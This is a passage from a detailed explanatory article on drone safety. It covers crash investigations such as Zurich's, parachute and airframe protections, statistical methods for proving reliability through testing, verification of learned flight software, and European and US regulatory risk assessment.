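After 22 seconds, the disagreement passed a limit, and the software ended the flight about 100 metres above the ground. The motors stopped and the parachute came out, but its connecting rope ran around a sharp edge of the aluminium frame, and the jolt of the parachute opening cut the rope. The parachute drifted into trees about 330 metres away, while the drone fell unbraked into a wood. The report puts the impact two seconds after the release, but a 100-metre fall takes 4.5 seconds even without air resistance, so either the time or the height is wrong.

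Kindergarten children were playing in the wood about 50 metres from where the drone hit the ground. Neither they nor their two teachers, who saw the crash, heard the electronic warning signal, which was faintly audible at the crash site. Nobody was hurt.

The remote supervisor could do nothing, because the vibrations did not appear in the data on his screen. A supervisor could not have helped much in an earlier accident either, in January 2019, when a nearly identical drone ended its flight within seconds of losing its satellite signal, although it was still flying stably. The board concluded that the drone could, in principle, have landed under power.

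Its recommendations to the Swiss aviation office follow the failures closely:

- The parachute must withstand the load of opening, and people on the ground must be able to hear the warning signal.
- A drone descending under its parachute must not threaten serious injury.
- The software should attempt a controlled end to the flight before it releases the parachute.
- Operators of higher-risk flights must follow safety bulletins for critical parts and software. The flight controller's manufacturer had published a relevant one in its online discussion forum weeks before the crash, though it did not yet cover the unit in this drone.
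- Drones should not take off in conditions that could cause icing or condensation, and should have spare rotors, particularly over populated areas.

Matternet removed the sharp edges, covered the contact points with steel, added a second cord and switched to the two sensors with vibration damping. It also reduced the maximum speed and permitted wind by a fifth.

### What a parachute can do

ASTM published F3322, a standard for drone parachutes, eight months before the Zurich crash. According to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board, the standard calls for both an automatic and a manual release. The parachute's lines must not tangle, and sharp edges must not cut or catch them. The standard also covers manufacture, testing and warning labels for emergency crews. It leaves the permissible impact energy to aviation authorities, most of which had set no limit when the standard was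 published.

A heavy drone can still be dangerous when its parachute opens correctly. The board calculated that the M2 would have landed with 118 joules of energy when empty and up to 165 joules when fully loaded. Both values exceed the 80 joules that many authorities have traditionally treated as the threshold for a fatal injury, a figure that dates back to military research from around the First World War. They are also several times the US limits, though the US rule is based on comparing injuries rather than energies.

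A larger parachute lowers the impact energy, but the drone drifts further because it descends more slowly. The descent speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the parachute's area. To bring the loaded M2 from 165 joules down to 34, the higher US limit, the speed would have to fall from 5 to 2.3 m/s, which takes nearly five times the area. The drone would then spend more than twice as long in the wind.

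The drone also needs height to open its parachute. If the software takes half a second to detect the fall and the parachute takes a second to fill, the drone drops 11 metres and reaches 15 m/s by the time the parachute is full, then falls several more metres as it slows down. The table uses a total drop of 15 metres and a wind of 8 m/s, the limit for the M2.

| Release height | Drift at 5 m/s descent | Drift at 2.3 m/s descent |
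|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Parachute does not open | Parachute does not open |
| 30 m | About 25 m | About 50 m |
| 60 m | About 70 m | About 160 m |
| 100 m | About 140 m | About 300 m |

These distances are longer than many city blocks, so a parachute released over an empty roof can set the drone down in the square next door. The operator therefore has to consider the density of people across the whole drift zone. The drone also descends at an angle, which enlarges the critical area. At 8 m/s sideways and 5 m/s down, it moves almost 3 metres sideways while falling the height of a standing adult.

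A parachute won't help if a delivery drone fails while hovering over a delivery spot, because the drone is too low for it to open. Parachutes are more useful for police drones, which often stay high. The police drone that fell in Taylor, Michigan, in July 2025 had no parachute. The force has since fitted parachutes to its drones, according to FOX 2 Detroit.

A more recent police drone crash shows how little time a pilot may have. On 1 June 2026, a DJI Matrice 300 weighing more than 7 kg was searching for suspects in West Bridgford, England, at about 380 feet (116 metres). The pilot received a warning to land and check the motor arms. Nine seconds later, the drone reported a propulsion fault, began to spin and fell onto a residential street, hurting nobody (UKNIP, *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire*, 2026, reporting the AAIB's findings). The fault was mechanical,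 as one arm had folded because its locking collar was not secure. The pre-flight checklist did not require checking the collar.

UKNIP mentions no parachute on this drone. A parachute would have had ample height to open at 116 metres, provided the spin did not twist its lines. If the drone hit at 25 m/s, its impact energy was about 2,200 joules, and slowing it to 5 m/s would have reduced that to 88 joules.

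### Light and breakable airframes

The airframe is the only protection that needs no trigger, power or sensor, and it works at any height. Foam bodies, shielded propellers and arms that fold on impact all lengthen the blow. If a drone of mass m hits at speed v and its structure crumples by a distance d, the average force on a body that stays still is

F = mv² / (2d)

A 1 kg drone that hits at 15 m/s and crumples by 5 centimetres exerts an average force of about 2,250 newtons. At the same speed, a 10 kg drone would have to crumple by half a metre to keep the force that low. Softness can therefore greatly reduce P for light drones, but it cannot make a 36 kg delivery drone harmless.

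A drone that breaks apart also endangers a wider area. In West Bridgford, wreckage covered about 20 metres of road, and the batteries landed on a footpath. Dense parts such as batteries and motors should stay attached while the rest gives way, and designers have to check where any arm built to snap off will go.

Light weight is not enough to prevent injury either. The drone in the Orlando case weighed only 1 kg, but it hit a child's chest at about 20 m/s with its propellers exposed. A cage around the propellers would have added weight and shortened flying time. It would probably have reduced the cuts, but might have done little to protect the chest from the impact.

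Extra rotors make falls less frequent. The Swiss board assumed that a motor fails once in 1,600 hours. In its simple model, a four-rotor drone crashes if any motor fails, so it would crash once in 400 hours. For six rotors, the board multiplied 6/1,600 by 5/1,600 and got one crash in about 85,000 hours. This counts each pair of motors twice and treats every double failure as a crash, although the board also says a six-rotor drone can survive two failures if the motors are not adjacent. Under the board's own assumptions, the figure should be closer to one crash in 430,000 hours.

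More seriously, both calculations assume that failures are independent. The MK30 has six propellers, and at Pendleton one wrong height reading stopped them all. Spare rotors help against worn bearings and bird strikes, but not against software that commands every motor to stop.

### Warning people below

A siren can reduce the number of people a drone strikes if those in its path hear it, understand it and have room to move. Matternet replaced the M2's intermittent beep with a continuous siren of 100 decibels. If that is the level at one metre, it falls by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, to about 74 at 20 metres and 66 at 50. People may hear the siren at those levels in a quiet wood, but traffic or a concert can drown it out.

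A siren is useful mainly in combination with a parachute. A drone descending under a parachute at 5 m/s takes 4 seconds to fall the last 20 metres, enough for an alert adult to step aside. In free fall from 60 metres, it covers those last 20 metres in about 0.6 seconds. People in a dense crowd have nowhere to step, and an alarm may make them push. Flashing lights help at night, when people are more likely to look up, but they draw little attention at a light show, where every drone is flashing.

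### Which measures deserve credit

A measure deserves credit only for the failures in which it would still work. Return to the worked example with 3 deaths per million flight hours and a target of 1. Suppose a parachute opens in 90 per cent of losses of control and cuts P to a tenth. The estimate falls to

3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.57

which meets the target. Now suppose that one loss of control in five comes from a fault that also stops the release signal, because the same software controls both. The parachute opens in only 72 per cent of cases, and the estimate rises to 1.06, which narrowly misses it. Nothing about the parachute has changed.

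In Pendleton, the software wrongly concluded that the drone was on the ground, so it would not have released a parachute. A separate trigger with its own accelerometer and battery would still have released one. In Zurich, the trigger depended on the flight controller's own check of its estimates. This worked, but it also ended the flight over a fault that the drone might have survived with better software.

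Learned landing-site selection should receive less credit by the same reasoning. It needs a working camera and a drone that can still steer, so it does not help after a loss of power. If half of all losses of control leave the drone steerable, and the software avoids people in 80 per cent of those, the estimate falls from 3 to 1.8. If glare or darkness caused the first error, it may also prevent the software from finding a landing spot, which would reduce the benefit further. An update to the perception network also invalidates the landing software's measured error rate, but not a parachute's drop tests.

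Most of this credit requires independence from learned software, but independence alone is not enough. The Orlando fence failed because of a wrong heading and the Zurich parachute because of a sharp edge, and neither failure involved a learned component. Having a second person compare the fence with the spectators' actual position addresses the first fault, and testing the parachute's release while it is attached to the complete drone addresses the second. None of these measures helps much in the last few metres of a delivery, so there the operator has to rely on a light airframe and an empty pavement.

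## How much testing shows that a drone is safe enough

Fences, parachutes and soft airframes reduce the harm from each fall, but the expected number of deaths also depends on how often a drone loses control. Operators estimate that rate mainly by flying the drone and counting failures, which are very rare if the drone is safe.

### The rule of three

If a drone loses control λ times an hour on average, its chance of flying N hours without losing control is e^(−λN), which is about 5 per cent when λ is 3/N. An operator whose drone has flown N hours without losing control can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most 3/N, because at any higher rate the chance of such a record would be less than 5 per cent.

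According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure are enough to claim a failure chance of at most 10 per cent, but claiming at most 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The framework requires assessors to choose the limit before the test. Otherwise they could run whatever test they had the resources for and then declare its result acceptable.

In the worked example with fairly busy streets, a drone meets the target of one death per million flight hours if it loses control at most once in 30,000 hours. Over the dense crowd, the limit is once in 600,000 hours. The table gives the test hours needed to show that a drone meets these limits, including for tests in which it fails once or twice.

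| Losses of control during the test | Hours needed for the streets | Hours needed for the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 142,000 | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 189,000 | 3.8 million |

A fleet that makes 6,000 deliveries a day, roughly Amazon's stated pace, flies 1,500 hours a day if each delivery takes 15 minutes. It would need 60 days without a failure to show that it is safe enough over the streets, and 1,200 days, more than three years, to show that it is safe enough over the crowd.

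Few drones that are safe enough would pass a test of 90,000 hours without a failure. A drone that just meets the requirement, losing control once in 30,000 hours on average, has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to lose control only about once in 850,000 hours, which is 28 times less often than the requirement allows.

The crowd test also cannot be done over a crowd. In the worked example, each fall into a crowd kills 0.6 people on average, so a single failure would probably kill someone. The evidence has to come from flights over emptier places.

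### Updates, shared faults and quiet suburbs

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, that failures are independent and that the test resembles later use. All three assumptions are doubtful for drone fleets with learned components.

A software update can change how often the drones lose control. If the company updates its fleet every two weeks, each version flies about 21,000 hours, which supports a claim of at most one loss of control in 7,000 hours. To reach 90,000 hours on one version, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for two months, even if it had found a type of cable that the detector misses.

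Some evidence from before an update can still apply afterwards. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a self-driving car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant when its learned core changes, if a simple safety subsystem without learned parts prevents most accidents. They call this a first approximation, because a new core makes different errors, which the subsystem may handle better or worse. A drone's runtime monitor and backup controller could play the same role, so a company could reuse more of its evidence if it rarely changed them.

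After fixing a fault, operators can restart the count of flight hours at zero, or keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure in the record is more cautious. In the street example, the more cautious choice depends on when the failure occurs. If it comes after 40,000 hours, keeping it in the record means flying another 102,000 hours, compared with 90,000 after a restart. If it comes after 80,000 hours, keeping it in the record requires only 62,000 more, so restarting is stricter.

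Drones that run the same software can also fail together, as two did at Pendleton. Suppose a rare kind of weather occurs once a year on average and brings down all 100 drones in the air. A fleet flying 1,500 hours a day then loses about one drone per 5,500 hours, more than five times the rate allowed over streets. Yet it has an 85 per cent chance of completing a 60-day test without meeting that weather. To show that such events are rare enough to meet that limit, the fleet would have to fly for about 16 years. A larger fleet would not shorten this, because each event would bring down proportionally more drones. The 90,000 hours should therefore span several seasons and cities, even though a large fleet could complete them in one dry summer.

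Hours flown over suburbs are weak evidence of safety over the city centre. If 5 per cent of the 90,000 hours were over busy squares, those 4,500 hours are enough to claim only that the drone loses control there no more than once in 1,500 hours. It probably loses control more often there than over suburbs, because of radio interference, reflected satellite signals and gusts between towers.

Flight records must therefore include the conditions of each flight as well as the hours. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends logging a monitor's decisions with the software version and the conditions, so that assessors can count successes and failures separately for, say, dry urban daytime driving. It also shows how a vague log can make software look better than it is. In its example, a monitor that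 allows or stops actions makes one error, either a false alarm or a missed danger, after a long run of correct decisions. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor's confidence recovers after a finite number of further correct decisions. If the log records the type of error, then under one plausible set of assumptions no number of correct decisions restores that confidence. This is because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make that type of error, in which case a single one proves the monitor is bad.

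A drone operator cannot tell from a log entry such as "emergency landing" whether the monitor raised a needless alarm or reacted too late to a real fault.

### Butler and Finelli's objection

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing can never establish the failure rates that airliners need. They considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure.

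They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If this trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if they fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate more than 300-fold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and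 Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that joint errors were much more common than independence would predict.

The rates in the street and crowd examples are far less demanding. Both fall within what Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability", between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million. Delivery fleets can also fly more hours than any airliner prototype could. Butler and Finelli's objection to testing alone does not rule out testing drones to these levels, but their objection to assumed independence still applies. Suppose a learned controller fails once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor and backup fail to save the drone in one of every 600 such failures. Multiplying these rates gives one loss of control in 600,000 hours, exactly the rate required over the crowd, after only a few thousand hours and a few thousand test failures. The result is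 valid only if the test failures are as easy to catch as those that occur over the city. Without that assumption, the engineer still needs 1.8 million hours of testing.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability levels that assessors can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

### Adding evidence from before the test

The main reply is that assessors know something about a system before it flies. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes how the debate of the 1990s led to conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining such knowledge with failure-free operation without overestimating safety. The assessor states only one belief, a confidence θ that the system's failure rate is at most some ambitious goal ε. Zhao and colleagues then work out the most pessimistic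 view that is compatible with that belief. For a drone that has flown N hours without a failure, the confidence that its rate is at most p is approximately

θ·e^(−εN) / ( θ·e^(−εN) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pN) )

In their example for cars, the goal is a hundredth of the fatality rate of human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million miles, and the classical method needs 275 million. The table applies the same formula to the drone example, again with a goal of a hundredth of the required rate.

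| Evidence before the test | Failure-free hours for the streets | Failure-free hours for the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence in the goal | 23,000 | 450,000 |
| None used (rule of three) | 90,000 | 1.8 million |
| 10% confidence in the goal | 156,000 | 3.1 million |

Strong confidence in a drone's safety before testing cuts the required flying by three quarters, but that confidence has to be justified. For flights over streets, the assessor would have to be 90 per cent sure that the drone loses control at most once in 3 million hours. Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifying a simple safety subsystem could justify this confidence. It would not do so if the drone's monitor shared a height sensor with the software it checks, however carefully the engineers had verified the code.

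A more practical approach is to expand in stages, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. Operators start where a failure would do little harm, then use a clean record there to justify the next, riskier stage. At the densities in the worked example, a drone that actually loses control once in 10,000 hours would fall nine times in 90,000 hours, causing 0.27 expected deaths over busy streets or 0.027 over a suburb. Starting in the suburb therefore reduces the expected deaths by a factor of ten if the drone is unsafe, but it teaches the operator little about flying in narrow streets.

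### The US durability tests

The United States uses durability and reliability testing to approve the design of some delivery drones. The aim, according to the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, is the same level of safety as in other categories of aircraft. The FAA published the criteria for the Wingcopter 198, a 53-pound (24 kg) winged delivery drone, in the Federal Register in 2022, along with its replies to comments.

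Wingcopter must fly the drone in all the conditions it wants approved, at the highest number of drones per pilot it proposes (up to 20), and with pilots of average skill. No flight may involve a loss of control, a collision with an obstacle, an escape from the permitted area, or an emergency landing or unplanned parachute landing outside the operator's recovery zone. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures was acceptable, the FAA answered none. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked that a failure not automatically restart the count of flight hours if the manufacturer finds and fixes its cause. The FAA did not grant this in its reply and said that the applicant must show reliability by successfully accumulating flight hours.

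The criteria don't specify a number of test hours. The FAA agrees on the number with each applicant and requires more for urban parcel delivery than for farm work. It had first planned to tie the hours to a maximum population density but dropped this because density doesn't capture local variation. A drone in a city might fly along a park where few people walk, while an industrial district with few residents may be full of workers during the day.

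The FAA tests the whole aircraft and does not examine how engineers wrote the software. EASA suggested requiring a structured development process, and two individuals asked for DO-178C, the standard for software in crewed aircraft. The FAA declined to require either, although it accepts DO-178C as one option. As a result, the FAA can approve a drone with a learned component whose behaviour nobody can read from its code, but the evidence covers only the situations that occur in the test flights.

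The tests leave out some of the faults and defences that mattered in earlier accidents. Manufacturers must show that emergency equipment such as a parachute does not interfere with normal flight, but they don't have to show that it works. The tests could therefore miss a weakness like the one in Zurich, where an aluminium edge cut the parachute's rope. The FAA also excluded bird strikes, one of the two most likely causes of that crash, because the drone is small and slow and carries nobody. Matternet (2022) announced that its M2, the model that crashed in Zurich, was the first non-military drone to receive this type of US approval, after a four-year evaluation.

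EASA also pointed out that testing with many flight hours makes it harder to change a design afterwards. The FAA replied that it was still developing a procedure for such changes. This procedure matters as much as the original test for a drone whose perception network improves every few weeks.

### Deliberate faults

Engineers cause rare faults on purpose because waiting for them to occur is slow. Amazon says it uses software to stop one of the MK30 drone's motors in flight and checks that the drone can return to its launch site. In another test, it disables the main flight computer and checks that the backup takes over. The company repeats both tests at many points in a flight, including just after launch and at the moment of delivery.

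Deliberately stopping motors is an efficient test. If each motor fails once in 1,600 hours, as the Swiss investigators assumed, a six-motor drone has a motor failure about every 270 hours. To keep the resulting losses of control below one in 30,000 hours, it has to survive at least 99.1 per cent of these failures. About 340 motor stops without a crash would show this with 95 per cent confidence, and a team can do them in a few weeks. The calculation assumes that test conditions match those in service and leaves no allowance for losses of control from other causes.

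Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought of. A commanded stop also doesn't reproduce the way a cracked propeller shakes the sensors before it breaks. Testing for errors like the one at Pendleton would mean feeding the software false sensor readings, individually and in combinations, after every update.

Amazon says it also tested obstacle avoidance by erecting a crane and flying a helicopter in the drone's path. In October 2025 two MK30s hit a crane in Tolleson. The crashes don't contradict Amazon's account, because a test with one crane at one angle and one time of day is weak evidence about thin booms in general. To test a learned detector, an engineer would have to vary the boom's colour and thickness, the background, the light and the approach angle, and report how often the detector missed the boom in each combination.

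### Simulating rare events

A simulator can fly many more hours than a fleet, but ordinary simulation wastes most of them on uneventful flights. Suppose a simulated drone crashes if a gust exceeds 15 m/s, which happens on about one flight in 100,000. An engineer would need almost 7 million simulated flights to estimate this rate to within about 12 per cent.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating strong gusts more often and giving each crash a smaller weight:

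estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ f(x)/g(x), summed over the flights that crash

Here n is the number of simulated flights, f(x) is how likely gust x is in reality and g(x) is how likely it is in the simulation. If real gusts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.3 m/s, and the engineer draws simulated gusts from an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 m/s, 37 per cent of the simulated flights crash. About 1,000 flights then give the same precision as the 7 million.

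The method saves computing time but does not make the assumptions more accurate. If the mean gust in a real street is 1.5 m/s instead of the assumed 1.3, the true crash rate is almost five times the estimate. Nobody has measured the wind in every street at that level of detail, and the rarest gusts matter most. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need validated simulation models or other detailed information. The *MonoRace* team's simulator, described earlier, predicted real crash rates poorly. Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for estimating how often they will occur.

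### Hazard analysis for learned control

Hazard analysis helps engineers decide what to test. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of component failures. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the system. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or applied for too short or too long a time. They then look for what could cause the dangerous cases and write requirements to prevent them.

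A learned controller that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no separate "avoid the obstacle" command to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the flight into phases and ask the same questions about each. They tested the approach on a simulated drone, modelled on the palm-sized Crazyflie, that had to deliver a parcel in a forest. They trained it by reinforcement learning, then flew it past a tree 20 times at each of five wind speeds.

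| Wind | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone also violated its minimum distance of 0.25 metres in calm air, even though every flight succeeded. An evaluation that counted only successes would have missed this. With three trees in a cluster, the success rate fell to 90 per cent. The analysts traced most failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak, and proposed training with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close. They did not report whether these changes helped.

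Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in its training. But after 20 flights without a failure, the true chance of failure could still be about 14 per cent, and after one failure in 20 it could be about 22 per cent, so these results do not support that conclusion for flights over people. The method was useful for identifying wind as the condition that needed more training and testing. It cannot guarantee finding every hazard, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare cases.

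### Proofs about neural networks

Mathematical verification can prove that a network never gives a certain output for any input within a stated range, which no number of test flights can do. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied a verification method called *Reluplex* to networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network had 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked never output "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within given limits of distance and speed.

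Each unit in such a network outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. The simplest method calculates the range of every unit in turn. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − y) outputs a number between 0 and 2. This is fast, but the ranges become too wide after a few layers because the method ignores that units depend on the same inputs. An exact method treats a unit's zero and positive outputs as separate cases. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so the method must rule out most of them without checking each one. Senczyszyn and colleagues say these methods face severe difficulties with larger networks and usually need simplified ones.

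By this measure, the small flight controllers described earlier can feasibly be verified. An engineer might prove that a network never commands zero thrust while the height reading is above 5 metres. That proof would not have helped at Pendleton, where the height reading was wrong. It also covers only one command. To prove that the drone stays within a metre of its path, the engineer has to combine the network with equations for the motors, the airframe and the wind, and the result is only as reliable as those equations.

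For perception networks, nobody can write a formula for all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph do not change the network's answer, but the proof does not cover a different pedestrian in different light.

### What European aviation guidance asks of machine learning

Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This does not work for a neural network, because no single number in it corresponds to a requirement. EASA set out an alternative called learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper. The developer must define the component's operating conditions and show that the data cover them. A cable detector that will work at dusk in the rain, for example, needs images of cables in those conditions. The developer must also keep the test data separate from the training data, estimate how well the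 network will perform in new situations, and check that it still behaves as expected on the aircraft's own computer.

The concept paper covers systems that assist or cooperate with a person and that learn from a fixed set of data before use. It excludes reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning in flight. It therefore suits an obstacle detector better than a learned flight controller. A drone that flies without continuous human control is also more automated than the systems the paper covers.

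In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, which would give the approach a more formal status. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the approach to individual areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft (drafts ARP6983 and ED-324), which was still unpublished when EASA's consultation began. A comparable document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts existing vehicle-safety standards to AI components.

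Learning assurance can reduce surprises, but it does not give a rate of loss of control per flight hour. Even with excellent data, a detector's error rate per image is a poor guide to missed obstacles per flight, as explained earlier. Learning assurance therefore supports the prior confidence in the Bayesian calculation but does not replace flight hours.

### Operators' records and who counts the failures

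*R-BED* grades evidence by independence, from self-assessment by the team that built the system to assessment by an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. Most published figures on drone reliability come from the operators.

Amazon reported 5,166 test flights with the MK30, totalling 1,300 hours. Even 1,300 hours without a failure would show only that the drone loses control less than once in about 430 hours. The MK30 had already crashed at Pendleton, but those crashes do not give a fair estimate of the crash rate in service, because Amazon was testing the drone at and beyond its limits.

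The journalists Banse and Sierra (2022) reported a different count for an older Amazon drone in *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time*. FAA records showed that the Pendleton range had had ten crashes serious enough to report since 2018. Nearly all involved Amazon, which crashed a drone almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022. Amazon said it expected such events when testing to the limits and had retired the model.

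The range's manager, Darryl Abling, called the crashes "a drop in the ocean" and said it would take a significant number to reach even a tenth of a per cent of flights. He expected 15,000 to 17,000 flights in 2022, more than double the total for 2021. If seven of the crashes happened in 2021, they made up almost a tenth of a per cent of that year's roughly 8,000 flights. Amazon's own crash rate must have been higher, since the 8,000 include other companies' flights. If flights last 15 minutes, a tenth of a per cent is one crash in 250 hours of flying, 120 times the rate allowed over busy streets.

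The number of recorded failures depends on how failure is defined as much as on who does the counting. A delivery drone that falls on an empty lawn may never appear in the statistics because of the US reporting threshold mentioned earlier, but the same fall would be a failure in an FAA durability test. Amazon said the MK30's collision with a cable in Waco ended in a safe contingent landing, but the FAA's test criteria would count it as a loss of flight because the drone hit something.

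Amazon's reported record for 2026 is consistent with the crash rate required over streets but does not prove that its drones achieve it. If Amazon made 300,000 deliveries of 15 minutes each, its drones flew 75,000 hours. Two known crashes into structures in that time suggest a rate of about one per 37,500 hours, with a 95 per cent upper bound of one per 12,000 hours. Any unreported crashes would make both rates higher. Most of the flights were probably over suburbs.

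Wing's 800,000 deliveries likewise don't give a failure rate without a count of failures. To compare operators, a regulator would need an independent count of all unplanned landings, along with the hours flown, the software version and the kind of place.

### Drones and delivery vans

Drone companies can argue that each flight replaces a road trip, and that roads are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues cite a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table uses this rate to compare road trips with flights by the drone in the worked example, which loses control once in 10,000 hours. The table assumes 15-minute flights, a customer who drives ten miles to a shop and back, and a van that delivers 150 parcels on a 60-mile round.

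| Way of getting one parcel | Expected deaths per billion parcels |
|---|---|
| Van on a full round | 4 |
| Drone over a suburb (0.001 people per m²) | 75 |
| Customer's car trip | 109 |
| Drone exactly at the target of one death per million hours | 250 |
| Drone over busy streets (0.01 people per m²) | 750 |

The result depends on which trip the drone replaces. Over a suburb, the drone is somewhat safer than a customer's special car trip to the shop, but about 17 times as dangerous as adding a parcel to a van's round. Over busy streets, it is more dangerous than either. A drone that just meets the safety target is still more dangerous than the car trip, because the target limits deaths per flight hour and the drone delivers only four parcels in that time. The illustrative inputs could easily be several times too high or too low, but over busy streets the drone is nearly 200 times as dangerous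 as the van. A fast delivery may also replace no trip at all, if the customer would otherwise have waited or gone without.

Critics reply that drones put different people at risk. Most people who die on US roads are in a vehicle and have chosen to travel. In 2013, about one in six was on foot or on a bicycle, so a billion customer car trips would kill about 18 people outside vehicles. A billion suburban drone deliveries would kill 75 people, all of them bystanders. Replacing the car trips with drones would therefore cut total deaths by about a third but quadruple deaths among people who gain nothing from the delivery.

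Whether that trade is acceptable is a moral question, and total deaths alone cannot settle it. But pedestrians did not agree to the risk from cars either, so the reply loses its force once the drone is also safer for people outside vehicles. To meet that standard in this example, the drone would have to lose control at most once in 41,000 hours over the suburb, and showing that would take about 124,000 failure-free hours.

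## Rules for flying over cities and crowds

No company can fly 124,000 failure-free hours before its first delivery, so regulators instead restrict where a drone may fly and how hard it may hit, and they demand more evidence as the number of people below rises.

### One drone through the European method

European Union law sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the "open" category need no authorisation, but they may not pass over gatherings of people, meaning crowds too dense for people to move out of the way easily. A delivery route over a city normally belongs to the "specific" category, which requires the operator to get an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The rules for the "certified" category are similar to those for crewed aircraft. EU law leaves police flights to the member states, so a police drone over a demonstration may follow different rules.

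The usual assessment method is SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), developed by JARUS, a group of aviation authorities from around the world. EASA brought version 2.5 into the EU rules on 29 September 2025, according to *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026), a notice from the Finnish transport agency Traficom. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out ten steps for meeting a target of at most one death per million flight hours.

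Suppose a 2 kg multirotor, 0.9 metres across and with a top speed of 20 m/s, carries medical samples over a city centre at a height of 60 metres. The operator first marks the ground at risk: the route, a margin for deviations, and a buffer in which a failing drone should come down. As a starting value, the buffer may be as wide as the flight height. Here, 60 metres is slightly too narrow, because by the earlier formula a drone that loses power at full speed could travel up to 70 metres horizontally.

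The next step is to determine the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the marked area.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside the method |

The busy streets in the worked example have 0.01 people per square metre, or 10,000 per km², so the drone scores 6. One crowded square on the route would raise the whole route to 7. The bottom row starts at 0.05 people per square metre and has no upper limit, so a crowd of 2 per square metre gets the same class despite being 40 times denser. With EASA's critical area of 8 m², a fall would kill 0.4 people on average at the row's minimum density. In the crowd, it would kill about two, even if the drone stopped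 after the second person.

The operator can then lower the class with protective measures. Each point of reduction represents a cut in risk of roughly 90 per cent. The parachute in the earlier example opened in 90 per cent of falls and cut the chance of death to a tenth when it did, so it reduces the risk by only 81 per cent. By this measure, it would have to open every time to earn a point.

The assurance level, from I to VI, depends on the final class and a separate air-risk class, which rates the risk of hitting crewed aircraft. Flights below 500 feet over a city normally fall into the third of four air-risk classes. The table covers the drone over both kinds of ground, assuming that air-risk class and counting only the basic credit for shelter.

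| Step | Busy streets | Dense open-air crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Starting class | 6 | 7 |
| Credit because most people are indoors | 1 point | None |
| Credit for a softer impact | 1 or 2 points | 1 or 2 points |
| Final class without a softer impact | 5 | 7 |
| Final class with a softer impact | 4 or 3 | 6 or 5 |
| Assurance level | IV in every case | VI without, V or IV with |

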